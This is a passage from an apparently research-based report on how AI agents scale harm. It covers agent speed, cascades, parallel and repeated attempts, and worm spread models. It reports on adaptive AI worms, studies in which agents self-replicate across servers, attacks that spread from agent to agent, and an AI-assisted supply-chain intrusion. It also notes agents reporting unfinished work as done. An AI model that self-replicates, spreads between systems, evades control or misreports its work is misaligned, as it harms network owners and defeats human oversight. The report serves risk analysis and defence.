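General Agents, a start-up, took the direct approach with Ace in 2025. Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 takes it further by working from continuous video. The developer's own account, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, explains how the company trained the model on ordinary screen recordings, of which the internet has millions of hours. Training on these recordings is difficult because they show what happened on the screen but not which keys the person pressed.

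The company therefore began with 40,000 hours of recordings that contractors had labelled with the keyboard and mouse inputs. It used them to train a model that infers inputs from changes on the screen. For instance, if a K appears in a document, the person probably pressed K. The model can also look ahead in the recording, so it can recognise a copy command from the text that someone pastes later. The company used this model to label 11 million hours of video, then trained FDM-1 on part of that video to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the video and actions so far.

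Standard Intelligence claims that its model FDM-1 runs at 30 frames a second and takes 11 milliseconds from capturing the screen to acting. The company achieved this partly by putting the model's chips and the virtual computers in the same cloud region. Connecting to a computer elsewhere would add more delay. The company also claims that one H100, a chip for running AI models, can control 42 virtual computers at once.

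FDM-1 works at thirty frames a second, but in many of those frames it may only move the mouse slightly or do nothing. The action counts for GPT-6 Astra treat a whole click or typed sentence as one action, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. FDM-1 also learned from recordings of people, so it may well move through a program at roughly a human pace.

The company's demonstrations show FDM-1 shaping a gear in a 3D design program, finding a bug in a mock banking app and, after further training on less than an hour of driving data, steering a car with arrow keys. The company's internal tests cover skills such as typing, hitting targets and operating interface elements. The company gives no success rate on OSWorld or another public test of whole tasks, so the published results don't yet show whether FDM-1 could complete an expense claim or whether it would do so faster than Astra.

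The short delay would help most when the screen keeps moving, as with the drifting pop-up on the booking site. Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.5 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, hundreds of times the delay Standard Intelligence claims.

### Tasks that agents finish sooner than people

People are still faster at very short tasks on a screen. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents on single interface components and found that the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest 21.5 times. The slowest averaged 72 seconds per successful task, which implies that people needed only three or four seconds. An agent can hardly be faster than a person on tasks this short, because one round of inference may take longer than the person needs for the whole task.

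Experts are also much faster than agents in software they know well. In *OSExpert* (2026), human experts averaged 11 to 48 seconds in professional software, depending on the group of tasks, and agents took about 5 to 50 times as long. The gap has probably narrowed, since the agents included OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, an early model, but agents would still compare better with ordinary users than with experts.

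The result reverses when an agent can replace many small actions with a few large ones, such as when it renames files or reformats a large table by command. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on work tasks that both had completed successfully. The agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. They were more than eight times as fast, even though each action took roughly three times as long as a person's.

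Agents are also quick at long office tasks, if an imperfect result counts. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort took an average of 15 minutes on 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, while the median task in the full set takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's estimate of about 40 minutes may be higher because the settings and tasks differed. Astra's partial score was 75.0%, and the 15 minutes don't include the time that someone who needs a correct expense claim must spend finding and fixing the mistakes. A malicious operator may not need to fix them, because a stolen folder with a quarter of its files missing can still be valuable.

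### When the software or the outside world sets the pace

For some tasks, the speed of the model hardly matters. In one of the applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, running experiments took 90% of the time, and a faster model would not have shortened them. Nor would a faster model shorten the wait for a large file to upload, for a website that accepts only a few requests a minute, or for a manager's approval.

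An agent's own speed matters most for harm that requires many separate decisions, such as searching an unfamiliar network for passwords, where the model has to process each result before the next step. It matters less when one command is enough. An agent can delete a thousand files with a single command, and the computer carries out the deletions far faster than the agent could make a thousand decisions. The speed of the network connection determines how long it takes to copy a large database, whether a person or an agent starts the copy.

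## What is gained by combining agents

When one agent is too slow or fails too often, its operator can run several together. This can make a task cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed, but an arrangement that improves one of these may do little for the others.

### A small model with a large one in reserve

Many steps of a computer task are easy. Once an agent has opened the right form, for example, a small model can type in the name and address faster and more cheaply than a large one. In a cascade, the small model works by default and the large one takes over only when something seems to be going wrong.

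Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, built a cascade around two common ways small models fail. Sometimes the model gets stuck and repeats the same click, so its failed runs are more than twice as long as its successful ones. Other times it drifts from the task, for example by changing the wrong setting and then continuing sensibly from there.

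After every step, two small text classifiers read the agent's recent reasoning and actions. One estimates whether the agent is stuck, and if so the large model takes the next step. The other estimates whether the agent has just completed a meaningful part of the task. If it has, a large model checks the screenshots from before and after that part against the user's instruction, and the cascade hands over control if the work has gone off course.

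The table shows results on OSWorld.

| Model or pair | Success | Time per model call | Cost per task | Steps taken by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone (small) | 43.3% | 2.6 s | $0.022 | none |
| Kimi K2.5 alone (large) | 60.1% | 8.3 s | $0.132 | all |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 4.5 s | $0.051 | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone (large) | 58.1% | 6.4 s | $0.881 | all |
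| EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | 4.1 s | $0.224 | 39.4% |

Wei and colleagues report savings of up to 74.6% in cost and 45.8% in time, but the cost saving comes from the pair with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the time saving from the pair with Kimi K2.5. The time saving is also per call, and the Kimi pair needed more steps than Kimi alone (25.2 on average, compared with 22.4). Multiplying steps by time per call gives about 113 seconds per task for the pair and 186 for Kimi alone, a saving of 39%. The gain was smaller on WebArena, a test of web tasks, where AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5.2 cost 38% less than GPT-5.2 alone, and GPT-5.2 still took 56.3% of the steps.

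The classifiers read only what the agent wrote about its own work, so a confident mistake can get past them. When GPT-5.2 labelled the same runs, the classifier for completed parts found only 64.9% of the completed parts GPT-5.2 had marked. A pair's success rate depended mostly on its large model, so a cascade reduces the cost of a capable agent but doesn't make it more capable. Newer models have also reduced the cascade's speed advantage. Claude Opus 5 alone averaged 86 seconds on a sample of OSWorld tasks, with a much higher success rate. Cost is probably a better reason than speed to use a cascade today. Some attackers have also paired a supervising model with one that executes its instructions.

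### A planner with parallel workers

A planner can split a task among workers that run at the same time. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ParaGUIBench, a set of 233 tasks such as comparing prices in several online shops or sorting a folder of documents. In their system, ParaGUI, GPT-5.4 plans and up to five copies of ByteDance's Seed-1.8 do the work. Each worker has its own desktop, because two agents on one desktop would both be moving the same mouse. All the workers can open a shared folder.

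ParaGUI works in rounds. The planner writes a separate instruction for each worker, waits for them all to finish, reads their written summaries and plans the next round. In one task, the agents had to colour every loss-making month red in a folder of spreadsheets. One worker found five workbooks in the folder, and the planner then gave one to each of five workers.

A round lasts as long as its slowest worker, so Yu and colleagues measure speed by the critical path:

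**critical path = the sum, over all rounds, of the most steps that any one worker took in that round**

Suppose looking in the folder takes 4 steps and the five workers then need 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The agents perform 54 steps in total, but the critical path is only 16 steps.

| System | Success | Critical path | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGUI, five workers | 46.4% | 38.7 steps | 0.81 million |
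| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 33.5% | 75.9 steps | 2.03 million |
| Seed-1.8 alone | 27.9% | 36.7 steps | 0.38 million |

ParaGUI took half as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more than its worker model, Seed-1.8, took when running alone. Seed-1.8 often stopped early with a wrong answer, which kept its step count low.

In a test on 51 of the tasks, adding a planner made the agents more successful, and adding more workers made them faster. Seed-1.8 alone succeeded on 17.6% of the tasks. The success rate rose to 41.2% with a planner and one worker, and was 39.2% with three or five workers. The critical path fell from 60.5 steps with one worker to 39.0 with three and 33.3 with five. The saving in time is probably smaller, because the critical path leaves out the time the planner spends thinking.

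The workers' reports are the weak point. ParaGUI failed 125 tasks and claimed success on 111 of them. In 59 of the 111, a worker had made a mistake, such as misreading a value, that the planner couldn't see because it receives no screenshots. In another 33, the planner had split the task badly or combined correct results into a wrong answer. It once told each worker to bookmark the cheapest item in its own shop, and no agent compared prices across the shops. In most of the remaining cases, a worker reported an unfinished job as done.

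ParaGUI also did badly when several workers had to write in the same document. It completed only one of the ten tasks that involved looking up information and writing it into a file. That was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, and ParaGUI took more steps.

### Limits on dividing a task

Part of almost every task has to happen in sequence. The planner can't hand out the workbooks before someone has found them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit. If agents can divide a share *d* of the work equally among *N* of them, the task becomes faster by a factor of:

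**1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d*/*N*)**

This formula has the same form as the one for faster inference in the previous section, with the number of agents in place of chip speed.

Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to check 90 contracts. It spends 10 minutes reading the instructions and writing the final summary, and one minute on each contract. Ten agents that split the contracts evenly finish in 19 minutes, 5.3 times as fast. Ninety agents need 11 minutes, and no number of agents can finish in less than 10, because splitting the contracts doesn't shorten the reading and writing.

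The ParaGUI results fit this pattern quite well. The drop from 60.5 steps to 33.3 with five workers implies the agents could divide about 56% of the work. With that share, the formula predicts 37.8 steps for three workers, close to the measured 39.0. If the pattern continued, even a thousand workers would finish these tasks only about 2.3 times as fast. This is a rough extrapolation from 51 tasks, and a better planner might find more work to divide.

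When people work with coding agents, their overall output can grow less than the amount of code they produce. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. In an internal survey in March, the median employee estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks that estimate is somewhat too high. Faster coding does little to shorten the time spent deciding what to build or agreeing on a design, which may explain part of the difference.

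Amdahl's law limits how quickly agents can finish one task, but it hardly limits how many separate tasks they can do. A fraudster who wants to write to 10,000 people has 10,000 tasks that hardly depend on one another. A hundred agents could finish them almost a hundred times as fast as one, as long as the email service doesn't block or slow them. Adding agents therefore speeds up harm to many separate victims more than it speeds up a long intrusion into one company, where each discovery determines the next step.

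### Repeated attempts

An operator can also give the same task to several agents and keep the best result. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. If each attempt at a task independently had a 20.6% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail with probability (1 − 0.206)¹⁰, or about 10%, so at least one would succeed about 90% of the time.

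That 90% is much too high, because 20.6% is an average over different tasks. An agent that always completes the same fifth of the tasks and never completes the others has an average success rate of 20%, and ten attempts at every task would not increase the share it completes. The formula applies to repeated attempts at a single task, using the chance of success on that task. It suits AISI's practice network better, because Claude Mythos Preview attacked the same network each time. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and if its true chance was 30%, three attempts would give an attacker a 66% chance of at least one success.

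Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, measured the gain from running several agents on the same task and choosing the best attempt. They ran ten copies of an agent based on GPT-5 on each of 361 OSWorld tasks, each copy on its own virtual computer. A model compared the screenshots before and after every action and described what had changed. A judge model read the descriptions of all ten attempts and picked the attempt it judged best. The success rate rose from 62.6% for a single attempt to 69.9%. With five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5, it reached 72.6%.

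More attempts help only if each agent has enough steps to finish. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that when the total number of steps was small, one agent using all of them did better than several agents sharing them. Four agents overtook the single agent once the total reached 200 steps, and ten agents had their largest advantage, 6.4 percentage points, at 1,000 steps.

### Why copies of one model fail alike

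The ten GPT-5 agents all succeeded or all failed on 202 of the 361 tasks, and had mixed results on the other 159. The published success rates imply that they all succeeded on about 128 tasks and all failed on about 74. Even a judge that always picked a successful attempt when there was one could therefore have reached only about 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 62.6% chance of success on every task, almost all tasks would have had mixed results, and at least one attempt would have succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tasks.

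Copies of a model have the same knowledge from training and the same gaps. If the model never learned where a photo editor keeps a certain setting, ten copies will probably all look in the wrong menu. Their actions still vary by chance, but the probabilities of each action are nearly the same for every copy. The copies also face the same obstacles. An unclear instruction may mislead them all, and a login that needs a physical key stops every one.

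Using different models helps a little. When GPT-5 attempted each task four times, at least one attempt succeeded on 74.7% of tasks. With two attempts each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 79.1%, and with one attempt each by four different models, it was 80.5%. All four models failed on about a fifth of the tasks, though some of these failures may be grading errors, since OSWorld's scripts can reject valid solutions.

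Correlated failure also affects oversight. If an operator uses a second copy of the same model to check the first, both may make the same mistake. If one copy has learned to pursue the wrong goal, the others probably have too, so a fault that looks rare in a single test may appear in thousands of agents on the same day. The similarity can also help defenders, because a safeguard that stops one copy has a good chance of stopping the rest.

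### Finding the success and discarding the failures

Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. On the 159 tasks with mixed results, the judge picked a successful attempt 78.4% of the time according to OSWorld's scripts. After people reviewed the disputed cases, the figure rose to 92.8%. Many of the judge's real errors came from wrong descriptions. In one case, the model that described the screenshots reported a colour setting of −17 as 17.

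Malicious operators often don't need a judge to pick out the agents' successful attempts. For example, a program can instantly check whether a stolen password opens an account. It is harder to pick the correct tax return from ten that agents have prepared, because the wrong ones may look just as tidy.

Failed attempts also have to be harmless to the operator. Ten agents that edit the same spreadsheet will overwrite one another's work, so each needs its own copy of the desktop. Huang and colleagues used TClone, the system that lets agents work in copies of a user's workspace, to create 16 copies of a running desktop on an ordinary computer. This took about 10 seconds and used about 9 GB of memory. A standard tool for saving and restoring programs took over 50 seconds and used about 14 GB.

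TClone saves time and memory by letting all the copies share the original's memory at first. When an agent changes something, TClone makes a private copy of only that part. Agents usually change little before they finish or give up, so most of the memory stays shared. Tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast with TClone as with full virtual machines.

Agents working on separate copies of a desktop still act on the same outside services, so if ten agents each try to pay an invoice, the supplier may receive ten payments. TClone therefore closes a copy's connections to outside services when it creates the copy, and its operator can require approval before the agent contacts them again. An attacker faces a similar problem, since ten failed logins may lock the account or alert its owner. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in an attack the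 tenth may have a much smaller chance than the first.

### Agents that share discoveries

Agents that work separately waste effort when they all run into the same dead end. If one agent finds that a file needs converting before it will open, it can tell the others so they don't have to work it out themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also exchanged messages on a shared board.

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings in a shared forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents recovered 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

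The agents clearly achieved more, but they also worked far more hours. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The Next Web describes no comparison with nine agents working separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from sharing. The problem may also have suited agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, describes Claude as at least as good as skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

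Sharing also makes the agents less independent. If one posts a false result, the others may spend hours building on it. Agents that read about a promising approach may also abandon their own, so the group explores fewer possibilities. An operator can limit both problems by letting agents work alone at first and share later, or by having a second agent repeat an important result before the rest rely on it.

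### How many agents can run at once

Parallel agents need virtual computers to work on and chips to run their models. The virtual computers are fairly easy to get. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rented four host machines from Amazon's cloud service, each able to manage 40 tasks at a time. The team completed 3,610 attempts in just under 16 hours, which would have taken a single agent about 37 days.

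Each attempt cost an average of $0.72 and took about 15 minutes, so such an agent costs roughly $3 an hour to run. A hundred agents would cost about $290 an hour, which many criminal groups could afford for a weekend. If a large company ran 30,000 at once, it would pay around $87,000 an hour, or about $2 million a day, which few criminal groups could afford for long.

These costs vary widely with the model and the work. The cascade of EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 cost about 5 cents per OSWorld task, so 100,000 similar tasks would cost around $5,100. Each of the nine research agents cost $22.50 per hour. Repeated attempts are expensive for what they add. Ten GPT-5 attempts raised success by 7.3 percentage points and cost $7.20 per task, plus a smaller amount for describing and judging them.

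Operators face limits besides money on how many agents they can run. Companies that sell access to models can cap how many requests a customer makes, and they may notice a sudden order for thousands of agents. An operator who runs an open model on rented chips avoids those caps but has to find enough chips to rent. Agents that work on real websites may also need thousands of separate accounts and network addresses.

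### The cost of long tasks

Some people argue that falling reliability will keep agents from working alone on long projects, because the operator has to pay for every failed attempt. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's measurements fit a constant risk of failure for each hour of a task. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length *T*, it then succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. For a task of length *t*, the average number of attempts until one succeeds is:

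**2^(*t*/*T*)**

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic's essay cites METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, and its chance of success halves with every additional 16 hours. Suppose also that each attempt costs $20 per hour of task length, and a person costs $100 an hour. A 16-hour task then takes two attempts on average and costs $640 with agents, compared with $1,600 for a person. A 160-hour task, about a month of work, takes 1,024 attempts on average and costs $3.3 million, compared with $16,000. The operator also has to check each attempt, and for difficult work the checking may cost more than the agents.

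This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of constant risk. Gus Hamilton later found that a risk that declines during a task fits METR's data about equally well. An agent that has understood the problem and chosen a sensible approach may be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. The average number of attempts is then 2^((*t*/*T*)^κ), where κ is less than 1. With κ = 0.7, a typical value for leading models in Hamilton's analysis, the month-long task takes about 32 attempts and costs roughly $100,000, which is far less than $3.3 million but still six times the cost of a person.

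Better models would also change the result quickly. If *T* rose to 80 hours, the month-long task would take four attempts, even at constant risk, and would cost $12,800, less than the person would cost.

An operator can lower the cost further by dividing the project and checking each part. Ten 16-hour parts need two attempts each, and the 20 attempts cost $6,400. If a person spends an hour checking each attempt, that adds $2,000. The saving depends on catching failures before the next part begins, and the ParaGUI planner missed most of its workers' mistakes. The saving is therefore most realistic for work that a program can check, such as code with good tests.

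The argument about cost applies best to a company that wants one correct result from a long project. A malicious operator may be satisfied if one attempt in fifty succeeds, and may pay nothing if the agents run on a stolen account. A misaligned agent inside a company doesn't have to earn back its costs either, because the company already pays for it.

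## How harm spreads from one system to many

An operator who wants more agents has to start each one and find a computer for it. Harm can also spread from system to system by itself, and it did so long before AI agents existed. In these four incidents, automated systems did most of the damage before people could step in.

| Incident | How the harm spread | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, 2003 | A program copied itself | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | At least 75,000 machines infected |
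| Flash Crash, 2010 | Trading programs reacted to one another | About 36 minutes, including most of the recovery | Almost $1 trillion in share value temporarily lost |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A faulty software release ran on a firm's servers | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million lost |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | A supplier sent a faulty file to its customers | 78 minutes until withdrawal | About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed |

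### Copying, chain reactions and central changes

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Each new copy looks for more computers to infect. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how it entered computers through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had already released a patch. The worm contained no code meant to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks and disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency service's computers. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

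In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another. A US fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. US regulators later found that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's sale contributed to the crash. No program copied itself, and each did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices.

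A change sent from a central system can reach many machines without spreading from one to another. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had loaded it kept crashing before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

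Staff at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed new trading software on seven of eight servers, and leftover code on the eighth began sending orders without stopping. While they searched for the fault, they removed the new software from the other seven, which activated the old code there too. The harm fell mainly on the firm itself, which lost about $10 million a minute.

AI agents could cause harm in all three ways. Agents at different companies might set off a chain reaction when they trade or negotiate with one another. Accidents may be most likely to spread through a central change, because thousands of customers can use the same model. If a developer releases a faulty version, it could affect all those customers' agents within hours. The developer can also withdraw the version centrally, but can't take back the payments and messages the agents have already sent.

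### The logistic model of a worm

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the growth of Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001:

**d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)**

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *t* is the time in hours. *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when almost every target is still uninfected. The right side contains *a* because every infected machine searches for more machines to infect. It contains (1 − *a*) because, as the worm spreads, random searches more often hit machines that already have it.

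*K* was about 1.8 for Code Red. Once the worm had a tenth of the vulnerable machines, each infected machine added 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 new ones per hour. At nine tenths, it added only 0.18. The solution of the equation is an S-shaped curve:

***a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))**

*T* is the time at which the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. Well before *T*, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/*K* hours, which is about 23 minutes for *K* = 1.8. Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes for Code Red, so these estimates are rough.

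The model assumes that the worm picks targets at random, that every infected machine searches equally fast, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak. *K* also rises with the number of vulnerable machines, because a random search finds them more often. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, *K* was only about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime. Patching therefore protects the patched machines and slows the worm's spread to the others.

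In a separate report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues estimated that Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a worm that never runs short of targets grows from one machine to 75,000 in about 2.3 minutes (log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2 doublings). If only 75,000 machines are vulnerable, growth slows as targets run out, and in the logistic model the worm infects half of them after 2.3 minutes and 90% after 2.7. Slammer reached its full scanning rate in about three minutes, but its last infections took longer than the model implies because its own traffic had jammed the networks.

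A worm that doubled every 30 minutes would need about 8 hours for the same 16.2 doublings, and nearly 10 hours to reach 90% of 75,000 vulnerable machines. The 30-minute doubling time is an assumption, at the fast end of what recent tests of self-copying agents suggest. Such a worm would be on four machines after an hour and 256 after four hours. Defenders who blocked it within four hours would prevent nearly all the harm, whereas an hour was already far too late to stop Slammer.

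### A worm that adapts to each machine

An ordinary worm can use only the flaws its author programmed it to exploit, so owners can stop it by patching them. An agent can look for a different weakness on each machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested this in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), using an isolated virtual network of 33 machines at the University of Toronto. The machines included Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices. The agent used an openly available model from 2025 that runs on a single GPU, a processor suited to AI models.

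In each of 15 runs, Guan and colleagues released the worm from one machine and let it run for seven days without human help. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). They also report a figure of 73.8%, which seems to be the 23.1 machines as a share of the 31.3 whose weakness the worm correctly identified.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to gain control of a machine succeeded, and the most common reason for failure was faulty code from the model. The worm still spread widely because other copies retried the machines where earlier attacks had failed. It also used published information to attack machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training, and gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners who wait weeks to install a patch would therefore have little protection from such a worm, even if its model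 is old.

The worm spread far more slowly than Slammer, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of model queries. Defenders would have far more time to notice it, and the researchers had not designed it to evade detection.

The test network was also much easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran security software, and all of them could contact each other. On a real network, the worm would have to find the few vulnerable machines among many well-maintained ones, and its failed attempts could set off alarms. The 70% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a company's network such a worm would capture, though the test does show that an agent can adapt and spread without a person guiding it.

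### Tests of self-replication

The model is the largest thing a self-sufficient AI worm has to copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server, copy a model and its control program onto it, and start a working copy there.

In runs where the agent didn't refuse, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 81% of the time. In such runs, GPT-5 never succeeded and GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%. The Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they copied an open model, Qwen3.5, instead of themselves. Their results measure the skills needed for self-replication.

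Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on one GPU, copied itself successfully in 33% of its runs. Air and colleagues then gave it one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, the new copy spread to Finland, and the copy there spread to India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each.

Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. The number of copies of a worm could double every 30 minutes only if every attempt succeeded and took just 30 minutes. If each attempt took 54 minutes and a third succeeded, the number would double about every 2.2 hours, and the worm would take about 35 hours to reach 75,000 machines. Even this slower estimate assumes a ready supply of suitable targets. In the experiment, the researchers told each copy which server to attack, and each server had one simple weakness and no defences.

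AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified self-replication among its tests of autonomy. According to Air and colleagues, AISI found that success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. There is therefore strong evidence that the ability has grown quickly, but only weak evidence that agents would use it without an instruction or a special prompt.

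### Computing hardware as a limit

Slammer was 376 bytes long and ran on whatever machine it infected. The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 16 minutes, and the new machine needs GPUs with enough memory to run it. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU-equipped servers that are both reachable and vulnerable.

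The Toronto worm partly avoids this problem. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to a model on a machine that has one, so the worm can also spread to an office computer or a camera. But these copies add no computing power, so as they multiply, they compete for the same few GPUs and each one spreads more slowly. In the logistic model, this means that *K* falls during the outbreak.

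The Toronto worm's early growth was linear, with about the same number of new machines each day, possibly because all copies in a run of the main experiments shared a supply of computing power that could handle about ten requests at a time. At roughly three new machines a day, a worm would need almost 70 years to reach 75,000. This is not a forecast, because a real worm could capture more GPUs, while one that started with a single GPU might initially be slower. How fast a worm spreads depends heavily on whether its computing power grows along with its number of copies.

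Guan and colleagues tested this separately on machines with real GPUs, giving the worm full access to them. It started a working local model and a new copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm can therefore take over computing power, at least on machines that someone else has already broken into. Five of the 33 machines in the main network represented GPU servers, probably a much higher share than in an ordinary office. But Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough to run the model they used. A worm could find thousands even if only a small fraction were badly protected.

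An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet can spread to machines without GPUs, but the provider can close its account. An agent might instead run an open model on rented hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. METR (2024) considered future agents and found no decisive barrier to their multiplying into the thousands or millions. It argued that they could buy hardware illicitly with money from fraud. Capturing 5% of the market for one type of email scam, for example, would earn them hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

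These judgements are compatible, because one describes what models could do by late 2025 and the other describes what more capable agents might do. The experiments by Air and colleagues also suggest that agents could avoid identity checks by breaking into servers instead of renting them. Hacked servers are less dependable, though, because the owner may notice that an expensive GPU is busy and switch it off.

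The hardware limit largely disappears when victims already run AI agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads from one agent to the next, so it can use the models its victims already pay for. On a private test network with OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, the attack succeeded 63% of the time across five models and continued over several hops. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can still cut them off. As companies connect more agents to one another, this kind of spread could become faster than copying a model onto new machines.

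### Reach through a shared supplier

An attacker can reach many organisations without a worm if those organisations have all given access to the same supplier. ConnectWise sells software to the outside firms that manage computers for small and medium-sized companies. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that ConnectWise's backup service copied customers' email and files from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software. An administrator at each customer approved the service once, and it could then read and change data without anyone logging in. In October 2026, attackers used a stolen credential that worked at every customer where an administrator had approved the service.

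The main wave of logins on 15 October lasted 2 hours and 21 minutes. Huntress, a security company, confirmed intrusions at at least 162 organisations. It later found login attempts at almost 1,000 organisations, and more than 300 succeeded. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, Microsoft counted attempts at more than 2,250 organisations, with over 200 logins in less than four minutes. It remains unclear how many organisations the attackers entered in total.

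ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on the same day, but discovered the misuse of its backup service only on 17 October and then took the service offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). The attackers had completed their main wave about two days before that. At one customer, they had also created credentials for other programs that would stay valid until 2028, so cancelling the stolen credential did not remove all of their access. ConnectWise could not see into its customers' accounts and could not tell them whether the attackers had been there, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). Taking the backup service offline also prevented customers from restoring lost data.

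This was a case of central reach. The attackers didn't need one customer's account to get into the next, so the number of compromised accounts didn't have to grow by doubling, and the logistic model doesn't apply. They could work down a list as fast as Microsoft's systems accepted their logins. A misaligned agent that managed such a service for the supplier would have the same reach without having to steal a credential.

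Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, and found that it had used ARTEX, a set of AI agents for testing computer security. It is harder to determine how much the agents added. Huntress saw the logins move through customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, and concluded that a script was probably working through a list. This doesn't require AI. Agents were probably more useful for exploring each customer's account afterwards, since the accounts differ. In some intrusions, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

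In a related attack, speed achieved little without access. Between 10 and 14 October, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, at a peak of 2,900 attempts per minute. All of the more than 151,000 recorded attempts failed. Some press accounts attribute the peak rate to the logins at ConnectWise's customers, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) shows that Microsoft treated the two activities separately. Huntress also saw attempts to use the stolen credential fail at 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade policy, mostly because those organisations had never installed ConnectWise's software.

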